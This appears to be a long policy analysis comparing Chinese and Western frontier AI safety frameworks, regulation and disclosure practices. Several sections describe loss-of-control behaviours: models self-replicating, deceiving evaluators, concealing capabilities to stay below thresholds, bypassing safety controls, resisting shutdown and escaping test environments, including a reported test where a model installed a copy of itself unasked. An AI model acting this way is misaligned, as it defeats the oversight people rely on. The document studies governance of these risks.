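Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI define fixed red lines in terms of outcomes, so a rival's release should not make an unacceptable outcome acceptable. The open-weight framework keeps the same red lines but bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models, so competitors can affect how much testing a developer does.

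Competitors' safeguards can also require Anthropic to strengthen its own. If a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so, though not necessarily to accept a delay. If all the developers of comparably advanced models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall standard. DeepSeek's levels include no such requirement, because they compare only what models can do. If Zhipu or Alibaba found a way to make dangerous knowledge much harder to restore after release, the level of DeepSeek's next model and the checks it faces would not change.

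## Who is bound by these documents, and who can enforce them?

None of the three main Chinese documents is law. Framework 2.0 and the open-weight framework are advice that developers can ignore, while DeepSeek's policy binds only DeepSeek, which can rewrite it. Nobody outside these organisations can enforce them. Western companies' policies have the same weakness, although California now attaches fines to some of them. China has binding rules for AI, but the research firm SemiAnalysis finds that none imposes duties based on what a model can do. Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe must also comply with the EU's AI Act.

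### Advice, promises and law

Framework 2.0 has an effect only if a developer adopts it, as DeepSeek did with the red lines. Even then, the developer sets its own rules. If Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI tightened a red line in a later version, DeepSeek could adopt the change, keep the old wording or write its own.

Shanghai AI Lab and Zhipu could apply the advice to their own models, the Intern family and GLM, but neither appears to have promised to follow the framework it co-wrote. Zhipu's delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 resembles the staged release that the open-weight framework recommends, but it came three months before the framework. Zhipu also has not yet fulfilled its Seoul pledge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists five other companies that have not fulfilled theirs, including MiniMax and 01.AI, two Chinese companies that joined the pledge later.

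DeepSeek has gone further by writing rules for its own releases. Yicai Global calls the document an internal policy. DeepSeek published only a summary, which it then took down. The full text could be stricter or looser than the summary, and DeepSeek could change it without outsiders noticing.

### Who decides at DeepSeek?

DeepSeek's ethics committee both implements the policy and oversees it, according to 凤凰网科技. The committee that approves a release would therefore also be responsible for catching a mistaken approval. Banks usually separate these jobs, so the people who approve a risky loan don't also check whether the approval followed the rules.

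The committee's membership makes this more of a problem, because all the regular members work for DeepSeek. Depending on how the company distributes the seats, the people who build and sell its models could outnumber the people who test them for danger. It is unclear from the published accounts how the committee would vote if the safety team wanted another month to examine an L2 model and the product team wanted to publish before a competitor did. It is also unclear whether management could overrule a refusal to publish, although the committee may never refuse, because managers sit on it.

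DeepSeek applies the policy to a model's whole life, but the remedies described in the Chinese press all concern its release, and none is a rule for stopping training. This matters mainly for loss of control, because a model that escapes control can do harm on the company's own computers before it is released.

The table compares decision rights in the Chinese documents with those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

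| Document | Who decides | Outside review | What outsiders can read | Can development stop? | Who can amend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 2.0 and the open-weight framework | The developer's own committees | For the most capable open-weight models, an outside audit | A system card, under the open-weight framework | Yes, in the red zone of Framework 2.0 | The authors |
| DeepSeek policy | The ethics committee, at L2 and L3 | Outside experts, if the committee considers them necessary | A model card | No such rule reported | DeepSeek, with committee review of major changes |
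| OpenAI, April 2025 | Management, on the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee can reverse the decision | Security audits at the High level; other checks are optional | System cards | Yes, at the Critical level | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, version 3 | The company; the chief executive, board and trust must all approve a report that relies heavily on rivals' behaviour | Anthropic advocates independent monitors inside AI companies | Regular risk reports | No unconditional promise since February 2026 | Anthropic |

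On paper, OpenAI's arrangement has one clear advantage over DeepSeek's, because a board committee that did not make the original decision can reverse it. But OpenAI chooses its own board, so the check is still internal.

### How firm are the Western policies?

The safety organisation SaferAI tried to measure this in December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each policy received between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, with more credit for a firm promise than for a phrase such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four broad areas. Two researchers scored the policies first, and two others reviewed the scores.

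| Area | Highest score | Median | Score for a company that copied the best policy on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | Anthropic, 34% | 18% | 54% |

The overall scores range from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. They are low partly because SaferAI chose a demanding standard, based on industries with decades of practice, so Anthropic's score doesn't mean that it has dealt with a third of the danger. Comparing the last two columns is more useful because it shows how much companies could improve by copying one another.

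The gap is widest in governance. Nobody has a settled way to estimate the risk from a frontier model, but methods for governing risk already exist in other industries. Even so, seven of the twelve policies did not cover internal audit, and most did not mention an executive in charge of risk. Only OpenAI and G42 described any outside check on whether their safeguards against misuse work, and both left it optional. None of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Discretion over when to invite outside experts, which DeepSeek has, is therefore common among Western companies too.

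SaferAI judged only what companies wrote, and it gives an example of why this is a serious limitation. The American developer xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its policy committed it to sharing test results. Grok 4 also exceeded specific thresholds for cyber ability in an earlier draft of that policy. xAI could amend its own limits, and the final policy, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

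SaferAI also helped write the policy of G42, one of the companies it scored, and discloses this in the paper. G42 came third with 24 per cent.

DeepSeek was not among the twelve companies SaferAI assessed, and its policy would probably have received mixed marks. The rule that it "must not" publish an L3 model without a margin of safety is firmer than much of what SaferAI reviewed, but the duty to "consider" a staged release at L2 would earn little credit. DeepSeek would get some credit for naming a committee, but the lack of anyone independent to challenge it would count against the company.

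California's SB-53 gives the Western documents some legal force. It requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. SaferAI's researchers note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The fine is also small for a company that spends billions on computing. The law may also encourage vague frameworks, because a company that promises to act "as appropriate" is much harder to fine than one that promises to stop at a stated test score.

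### Promises to stop

Four companies scored 50 per cent on the criterion for halting development, and none scored higher. OpenAI promised to halt further development at its Critical thresholds, but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Meta promised to stop if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise might not apply if a rival's model could do the same damage. xAI wrote that it "may" shut a system down temporarily.

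Anthropic was the fourth. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, in which Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic removed its unconditional pause pledge in February 2026, so the 50 per cent score no longer describes its policy.

Even the old pledge had an exception. If another developer reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small. The change in February was still substantial, because the company no longer promises to stop by default. It also shows how easily a company can drop a voluntary commitment, since outsiders could object to the decision but not block it.

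Companies sometimes stop without such a pledge. In November 2026, Liu reports, OpenAI said it had paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards. That decision and Anthropic's postponed training run are better evidence of caution than a sentence in a policy. But outsiders could not have required either decision, and they cannot prevent either company from deciding differently next time.

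DeepSeek's L3 rule has an advantage here because the weights stay private until someone makes the case for publishing them, even when the committee disagrees or the testers run out of time. Under a promise to pause training, by contrast, training continues until someone decides that the company has reached the point at which it must stop, however long that decision takes.

### The state framework, 2024 to 2026

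The Chinese government's list of AI dangers is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework (the "state framework"), written under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It covers risks from biased training data to weapons, and has included loss of control since the first version. The last of the "ethical risks" in *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) is that a future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans.

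Parts of Version 1.0 also resembled a frontier risk framework. TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill needed to design, make or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It advised developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of their training data, the safeguard that Concordia AI and Zhipu considered most promising two years later.

TC260 proposed that the authorities register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and require protection at every stage from design to maintenance. State requirements would then have depended on what a model can do. But TC260 gave no figure for the threshold, and it only recommended that this "should" happen.

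The regulator released an expanded version in September 2025. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the new text described a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, after which an AI might gather resources and seek power. It also added the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development.

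Version 3.0, of September 2026, is more concrete about how a model might evade oversight. The Indian Express reports that it covers models that take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, conceal their capabilities and bypass safety controls. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* also mentions resistance to being switched off. Testers can already look for most of these behaviours, whereas the self-aware machine described in version 1.0 was speculative. Shanghai AI Lab's tests for sandbagging and deception already cover some of them.

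If TC260's registration threshold were in force, a model that concealed its capabilities could stay below it. A regulator would need testers who can detect the concealment, or a second trigger that the model cannot influence, such as the computing power used to train it.

The state framework is a recommendation in all three versions, so ignoring it is not in itself illegal. Chinese developers probably take it more seriously than they would take advice from a research institute, because the regulator behind it also writes binding rules.

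### Rules for AI agents

China has moved closer to binding requirements for AI agents. In May 2026, the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. CNA reports that developers have to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own and keep the final say.

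If an agent that manages a company's purchases starts ordering from a supplier its owner has rejected, the developer would need a way to notice the orders, stop further ones and cancel those already placed. These requirements concern what the agent does, so they apply to fairly simple agents as well as frontier ones. They are useful for everyday accidents, but they don't set a level of hacking skill at which a developer should stop offering the agent.

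China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the first of its kind in the world. Chinese law distinguishes mandatory standards, which companies must follow, from voluntary ones. A mandatory standard would give regulators something to enforce, which none of the frontier frameworks does. Its value will depend on the tests it contains. If it only required a working stop button, a developer could comply without measuring whether the agent might try to avoid being stopped.

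Officials are aware of this second problem. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the internet regulator, called for particular vigilance against frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. A test for this behavior would have to examine the model as well as the product built around it.

### Can state rules replace company policies?

According to SemiAnalysis, China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require frontier developers to assess the risks of a model's capabilities or publish the results. On this reading, a Chinese company that trained a model to be very good at finding software flaws would have no legal duty to test it for misuse.

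The opposing view is that China does not need Western-style company policies because state regulation serves the same purpose. CNA describes a system of developer obligations, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. The best evidence for this view comes from 2023, when Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its generative AI rules, and launched major products only after the rules took effect that August. No voluntary framework has stopped a whole national industry at once. Companies also can't drop a government rule because a rival has overtaken them, as they can with their own policies.

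But the 2023 example is about online services for the public. The regulator could delay those without knowing which models were dangerous, because none of the companies wanted to launch before the rules were ready. Publishing weights is different. According to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, Chinese regulation had until recently dealt mainly with public online services inside the country, and companies treated the open-weight models they published on international platforms as research tools. A model could therefore have been available to criminals abroad without becoming a regulated service in China.

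Each view is right about a different kind of release. The state has real power over chatbots in China, and that power is probably stronger than any company's promise. SemiAnalysis's reading fits the evidence better for downloadable weights, which DeepSeek and Zhipu wrote their documents about.

State supervision also leaves the public with less information. The South China Morning Post reported in 2025 that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce the results of their frontier risk tests. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, linked this silence to Beijing's caution about such information. Officials may know more about DeepSeek's models than any outsider does, but that does little to help a hospital in Brazil that has downloaded the weights, or one that has to defend itself against an attacker who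 has downloaded them.

If the Ministry of Commerce uses the draft export controls of October 2026 to restrict the use of "world-leading" models abroad, a binding Chinese legal duty will depend on how capable a model is. TC260 had already reminded developers in 2024 that anyone supplying models to foreign users must comply with export controls. The new controls could affect open weights more than any safety framework does, because a developer cannot put a model on a public website and keep foreigners from downloading it. But the test would be whether the model leads the world, which is a poor measure of danger. The controls might allow the export of a second-best model that can help someone make a biological weapon, while restricting a harmless but commercially valuable one.

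### What can European law require?

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, even if the model is free. DeepSeek or Alibaba can therefore have duties under the Act without an office in Europe. Developers of freely licensed open models are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

The Act presumes such a risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train the model. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters active at any one time and by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A hypothetical model with 40 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need

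6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁴

calculations, about a third of the threshold. With the same number of parameters, it would cross the line at roughly 42 trillion tokens. A developer that trains efficiently could therefore produce a very capable model without triggering the presumption. The European Commission can still classify the model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach, but it has to make that decision itself.

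The developer of a model above the threshold must test it, including by simulating attacks, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. A developer that signs the Code of Practice to show compliance must give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing these risks. The Code calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework, defined as one that "goes beyond best practice" (quoted in METR, 2025). A developer that doesn't sign must demonstrate compliance another way.

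DeepSeek's policy could be a starting point for such a framework, but a summary would not be enough. The AI Office would want to see how the company measures its margins of safety, and European officials would be the first outsiders known to review that judgement. The details need not become public, because the developer submits the framework to the AI Office.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

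These powers work best against a company that sells access to its models in Europe, because the company could lose customers there. They are weaker against one that only publishes weights, earns nothing from European users and keeps its assets in China. The Commission could press hosting platforms to take the files down, but copies already downloaded would remain. To prevent a dangerous release, the AI Office would have to examine the developer's framework before the weights went online.

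## How much of their language comes from international consensus statements?

Some of the Chinese documents' language on early warning and loss of control comes from international statements, but little of their language on weapons, hacking or manipulation does. Shanghai AI Lab's yellow line closely follows a proposal that Chinese and Western scientists made in Venice in 2024. The lab's definition of loss of control repeats one from the first International AI Safety Report almost word for word. DeepSeek probably got these ideas indirectly, through Framework 2.0. The developers' documents mostly leave out the statements' demands for registration, verification and international oversight.

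### The statements

The most demanding statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists and policy experts from China and the West. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines for AI systems. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that countries could verify, safety assurances from developers, and research on systems that are safe by design. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a wider appeal, followed that year. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations signed it, seeking a binding international agreement by the end of 2026. DeepSeek published its summary four weeks before that deadline.

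The other texts review evidence or set research priorities. More than 100 experts, nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, guided the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026). The UN scientific panel's preliminary report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

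The Singapore Consensus lists the safety research that its contributors consider most urgent. The 2025 edition covered assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after deployment. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) added societal resilience as a fourth area, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They call the text "not a policy document", and funding all the research it lists would not give a developer a rule for when to withhold a model.

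These statements are not independent of one another. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed the Beijing statement and also sit on the Singapore steering committee, and Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report. A phrase that appears in three of these texts may therefore come from one overlapping group of people.

### The Beijing red lines, clause by clause

The table compares each Beijing red line with its nearest equivalent in Framework 2.0 and in DeepSeek's policy. The Framework 2.0 column draws on the topics Tse and colleagues listed and the tests Shanghai AI Lab ran.

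| Beijing, March 2024: no AI system should... | Framework 2.0 | DeepSeek policy | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Part of loss of control; no separate line for AI research | Loss of control; copying not mentioned in reports | Merged into a broader category |
| Act to increase its power and influence unduly | No separate line | Not mentioned in reports | Dropped as a line of its own |
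| Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Separate biological and chemical lines | Chemical and biological weapons, from design to use | Nuclear weapons dropped; later stages added |
| Be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm | Cyber offence, including help for human attackers | Large-scale cyberattacks | Widened to include assistance |
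| Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines | Tested as part of loss of control | An example of a tendency to assess | Merged into a broader category |
| (No equivalent) | Large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation | Manipulation of large populations or key decision-makers | Added |

Three of the five Beijing red lines cover the possibility that an AI system might, on its own, copy itself, seek power or deceive the people responsible for it. The developers' documents group these behaviours under loss of control. A single category is easier to manage, but a developer can then treat one of these behaviours as a warning sign when the scientists had treated it as a limit.

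Shanghai AI Lab and the scientists who set the Beijing line both use the words "red line" for self-replication, but the Lab's limit seems to be looser. In the Lab's later test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually set up a separate installation of itself, although the Lab had told it only to keep a service available. This could count as crossing the Beijing line, because nobody explicitly approved the copy. However, the Lab had supplied a ready-made software package, which could count as human assistance. In its 2025 tests, the Lab rated most models green for self-replication.

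TC260's state framework is closer to the Beijing list on these points than the developers' documents are. Its 2024 version described an AI that acquires outside resources and copies itself, and version 3.0 covers models that deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. TC260 also kept the risk of nuclear weapons, which the developers dropped. If the Beijing statement had any direct effect in China, the state framework is a better place to look for it than DeepSeek's policy.

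The Chinese documents' wording on weapons is stricter than the Beijing statement's in one respect. The Beijing participants objected to a "substantial" increase in ability, whereas the biological red line in Framework 1.0 covers any lowering of barriers. The developers also consider acquiring, spreading and using a weapon, as well as designing one. The European Union's Code of Practice lists similar stages but the Beijing statement does not, so this addition probably came from another source. Manipulation probably did too, since it is in the Code but not on the Beijing list.

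The Beijing participants said developers should have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a red line. DeepSeek's rule for L3 models works the same way, except that DeepSeek judges its own evidence.

### Early warning, thresholds and human control

The yellow line has the clearest precedent. In September 2024, participants in the Dialogues met in Venice and proposed "early-warning thresholds", capability levels at which a model may be about to cross a red line. Models below these levels would need only limited testing, while more advanced ones would need more rigorous assurance. The participants presented the idea as a way to build on voluntary schemes such as responsible scaling policies.

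Shanghai AI Lab published *Towards AI-45° Law* that December, three months after the Venice proposal, and its yellow line matches the proposal on all of these points. A match this close is unlikely to be a coincidence. The idea probably came from Anthropic's policy and reached the Shanghai paper through the Venice proposal, so in this case the Western policies and the consensus statement are both sources.

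Shared thresholds have spread less widely. Tse and colleagues cite the United Nations panel's call for shared and standardised thresholds but set no figure. Casper and Mindermann list "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk" among the research still to be done, which suggests that no agreed number existed to copy. DeepSeek has adopted the red lines in Framework 2.0, which is a modest step towards shared thresholds because two organisations now describe unacceptable outcomes in the same way. They still sort models by different methods, so a model in the framework's yellow zone could be L1, L2 or L3 at DeepSeek.

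The best evidence of borrowed language on human control is a shared definition of loss of control. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the web page for Shanghai AI Lab's safety work, defines it as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, uses the same words. Both texts also distinguish active loss of control, in which a system undermines its overseers, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually stop overseeing it. The Lab almost certainly took its definition from the report, either directly or through a text that had copied it.

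DeepSeek's version of loss of control seems to leave out the passive form. 观察者网 reports that the company looks for systems whose goals drift and which eventually escape human control, which is the active form. Casper and Mindermann also worry about the passive form, warning that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety tests, and that their staff may struggle to check the results. A company could pass DeepSeek's loss-of-control test while handing more and more of its testing over to AI.

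The phrase "human control" is weaker evidence of international borrowing than the definition, because it also has a domestic source. China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, said the state framework's core objective had changed from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. DeepSeek could have picked up the phrase from the regulator without reading any international statement.

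### The same people on both sides

Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab helped to write both the international texts and the Chinese frameworks. Concordia AI's Brian Tse and Shanghai AI Lab's director, Zhou Bowen, sat on the steering committee of the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI was one of its lead writers, with Casper and Mindermann, and is the second-listed contributor to the open-weight framework. Casper gave feedback on that framework, as did Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, who also coordinated writing for the Singapore Consensus and worked on the International AI Safety Report. Hu Xia and Shao Jing contributed to the Singapore Consensus and also co-wrote version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

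This overlap makes it easy for ideas to pass in either direction. Framework 2.0, the 2026 Singapore Consensus and the United Nations panel's preliminary report all came out in July 2026. None depended on the others being finished, and people who worked on two of them could carry a phrase from one draft to the other. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) shows similar timing a year earlier, when China's main AI conference brought experts to Shanghai in late July. Framework 1.0 and the Shanghai statement both date from that month, so the statement is an unlikely source for the framework.

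Societal resilience is the best example of a shared idea. It became a fourth area of the Singapore Consensus in July 2026 and a fourth dimension of the open-weight framework in November. Galeev is a named writer of both. Tse and colleagues cite the Singapore Consensus for it, but also *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper from the British research centre GovAI. The Singapore Consensus may have prompted them to add the dimension, but the idea did not originate there.

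Their advice on open weights overlaps even more. Both texts recommend testing a model after deliberately retraining it to cause harm, filtering the training data, finding better ways to remove dangerous knowledge, tracing modified copies, and strengthening society's defences. Casper had discussed many of these measures in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* in March 2026, before either text appeared. The simplest explanation is that the same small group of specialists contributed this advice to both texts.

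Taking part in international consensus work does not seem to be what leads companies to publish a policy. Alibaba and ByteDance employees contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Baidu and MiniMax, and recommends "capability thresholds set in advance" for widespread, hard-to-reverse harms. None of these five companies is known to have published such thresholds. DeepSeek, which has published a policy, appears on neither list of contributors. The contributors took part as individuals, and both lists are short, so this proves little about any one company.

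### What the citations support

Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* about fifteen times, the Singapore Consensus four times and the United Nations panel three times. They do not mention the Beijing or Shanghai statements, both of which call for red lines.

Most of these citations support factual claims. Six of the references to the International AI Safety Report concern the benefits of open weights, and others concern the difficulty of testing or how small risks add up across releases. The rules come from other sources. Tse and colleagues cite *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, an academic paper, when they argue that open-weight models need a different margin of safety, and they cite Framework 2.0 for the red lines themselves.

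DeepSeek credits Framework 2.0 and, more vaguely, an emerging international discussion. It also seems to have drawn on the open-weight framework. Tse and colleagues begin by listing five benefits of open weights: faster academic research, economic innovation, transparency, local control of data, and customisable defences that make users less dependent on a single point of failure. According to 观察者网, DeepSeek's summary opens with the same five benefits in the same order, but refers to a single service provider instead of a single point of failure.

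A list of five items in the same order is much stronger evidence of a link between the two texts than the similar remark about release channels. Probably either DeepSeek drew on the open-weight framework or both documents drew on the same earlier text. Yet DeepSeek did not copy the other framework's rules, so similar wording is poor evidence that a company has adopted the same commitments. DeepSeek's framework has no lower threshold for open weights, requires testing for loss of control before release, and uses three dimensions of risk without adding resilience.

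### Could older Western policies explain the similarities?

The first company frameworks came out in late 2023, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) recounts. That was several months before the Beijing statement, so anyone drafting a Chinese framework in 2025 could have read the company policies directly.

The procedures in the Chinese documents look more like those in the Western policies than anything in the consensus statements. METR identifies common elements in the Western documents, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, and conditions for halting a release. The Beijing statement has no comparable procedures for companies. It doesn't define an intermediate zone, list safeguards for a model that is dangerous but manageable, or provide for an internal committee to approve launches.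 Framework 2.0 and DeepSeek's policy both need such procedures, and the Western policies offered a working example.

DeepSeek could also have drawn on a template in Chinese. METR wrote an example policy for an imaginary developer, based mainly on a draft of the EU Code, and released it into the public domain in English, French and simplified Chinese. It covers the same four risks as the Code, which are nearly the same as the four in DeepSeek's policy. There is no evidence that DeepSeek used the template, but a company that wanted to write a policy quickly could have taken most of the headings from it.

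The distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do could also have come from several sources. Participants in the Shanghai dialogue wanted red lines to take account of both. The EU Code also lists capabilities and propensities among the sources of risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) comparison of the Code with company policies. DeepSeek's use of the distinction fits either source equally well.

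Chinese officials have long used the term "red line" for limits that nobody may cross, such as the minimum area of farmland the country must preserve. The Beijing statement may have encouraged Shanghai AI Lab to apply the term to AI, but the lab probably did not need foreign scientists to suggest it.

### Demands with no counterpart

The Beijing participants wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. TC260 suggested something similar six months later, though China had required some online services to register their algorithms since 2022. The developers' documents contain nothing similar, but because no regulator keeps such a register, the omission is weak evidence of whether the drafters had read the statement.

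The same applies to international oversight. Under the Beijing proposal, a country's access to global markets would depend on whether its AI rules passed an international audit, a system only governments could set up. None of the Chinese developers' documents gives a foreign or international body any say over a release.

A company could, however, invite verification without waiting for a treaty. The World Internet Conference report proposes ways for outsiders to check safety commitments, compare them and track them over time. The open-weight framework partly does this by recommending an outside audit for models that exceed the best closed ones. DeepSeek's model cards include any outside test results, but not necessarily the model's level or its margin of safety, so outsiders may be unable to track either.

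Accident reporting is similarly underdeveloped. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses. DeepSeek's ethics committee receives reports of serious incidents, but the published accounts mention no duty to pass them on to other developers. A developer whose model had the same flaw might therefore learn of it only after a second accident.

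The World Internet Conference report advises keeping the option of human takeover, rollback or shutdown for severe and irreversible harms, which conflicts with open release because a developer gives up all three on publishing a model's weights. Taken literally, the advice would rule out publishing the weights of any model that could cause such harm. That is stricter than DeepSeek's L3 rule, which allows an exception for a model with a documented margin.

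### Telling influence from a common source

Unusual wording is better evidence of borrowing than shared topics, since almost everybody who studies AI risk lists cyberattacks and biological weapons. Framework 2.0's term for enabling capability, 使能能力, is rare in ordinary Chinese, and 观察者网 uses it in describing DeepSeek's risk analysis. That supports DeepSeek's own account of where its red lines came from. The template can be checked in a similar way. If DeepSeek's original Chinese text matched METR's translation where Framework 2.0 used different words, that would be good evidence that the company had used the translation.

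Revisions offer another test. When a definition changes in a consensus statement, a document that depends on the statement should adopt the change within a version or two, while one that merely shares an older source should not. Resilience is an early example. The open-weight framework adopted it four months after the Singapore Consensus did, and DeepSeek left it out a month later. This fits a pattern in which new ideas enter the frameworks that Concordia AI helps write, and reach a company only if it adopts the relevant part. But one case can't establish the pattern, and DeepSeek may have finished its draft before the open-weight framework appeared.

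Drafts and interviews would reveal more about the language's origins than any comparison of finished texts. A researcher could ask DeepSeek's drafters which documents they consulted and, especially, which proposals they rejected and why. If they considered a separate red line for self-replication and rejected it, the Beijing statement influenced their discussion even though the policy doesn't show it. If nobody raised the subject, the similarities probably came through Framework 2.0 alone.

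## Do Chinese developers' releases follow the documents?

There is little evidence that Chinese developers' releases follow the documents, but few companies publish enough for outsiders to check, and most releases came before the documents. Zhipu's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 came closest to following them. Zhipu released the model in stages, much as the open-weight framework later recommended, but the model card contains no results from the safety tests that the company had promised to finish first. All the models DeepSeek released up to November 2026 predate its policy.

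### Safety results for 31 of 857 models

The broadest evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun. The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of the models (3.6 per cent), and that only nine (1.1 per cent of the total) had one available at or before launch.

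The other 22 results came out after the models did. A late result is still useful for a hosted model, because the developer can change or withdraw it, but for downloadable weights the only decision a result could have informed was whether to release them, and that had already been made.

According to the Arabic-language news site Arab48, the list consisted of 741 product models and 116 research models. SemiAnalysis recorded each model's release date, licence and whether the public could download it. The researchers searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a figure or a substantive finding on safety, such as how often the model produced harmful output, leaked private information or complied when users tried to get round its refusals. They also counted tests of dangerous capabilities, but not general statements that a company had evaluated a model or trained it to be safe.

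SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, while 31 had a result. The other 13 are unexplained in the press accounts.

The researchers did not count a main model's result towards its other sizes and versions, which lowers the share. A company that publishes a model in eight sizes and reports thorough tests of only the largest scores 12.5 per cent, while a rival with a single model and an identical report scores 100 per cent. SemiAnalysis itself warned against ranking the companies, because they name and divide their models differently. If the 31 results came from 31 different model families, and the average family had five members (an invented figure), about 18 per cent of families would have a published result, which is much higher than 3.6 per cent but still low.

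It also makes sense to count each version separately. In Shanghai AI Lab's tests, switching on step-by-step reasoning more than tripled one model's hacking score, so results for the main model may not reliably predict those for a version that the developer has trained further for programming.

Developers that publish no test results may still have run tests. Baptista, in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, stresses that SemiAnalysis assessed public disclosure, not what companies did internally. DeepSeek is known to have run private evaluations. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank under the industry ministry, also tests Chinese models. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT has found high risks in some of them but anonymises most of its results. SemiAnalysis could not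 count anonymised results in its review because nobody can match them to named models.

The dates are a bigger problem for using the 3.6 per cent to judge whether companies follow the frameworks. The review goes back to 2021, but Framework 1.0 appeared only in July 2025. The two documents known to call for a public card with each release, the open-weight framework and DeepSeek's policy, came out after the review's cut-off date. A company could have run every test in Framework 2.0 privately and still have counted as silent.

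SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model together with public tests of its dangerous capabilities in all three of cyber, biology and loss of control, the risks the frameworks exist to deal with. Tencent came closer in November, when its system card for Hy4 included results for cyber and biology.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports or system cards for some of their major launches, so they would almost certainly do better. But they also release many smaller versions of their models, and the same method of counting would lower their shares.

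### Failing grades in China, America and France

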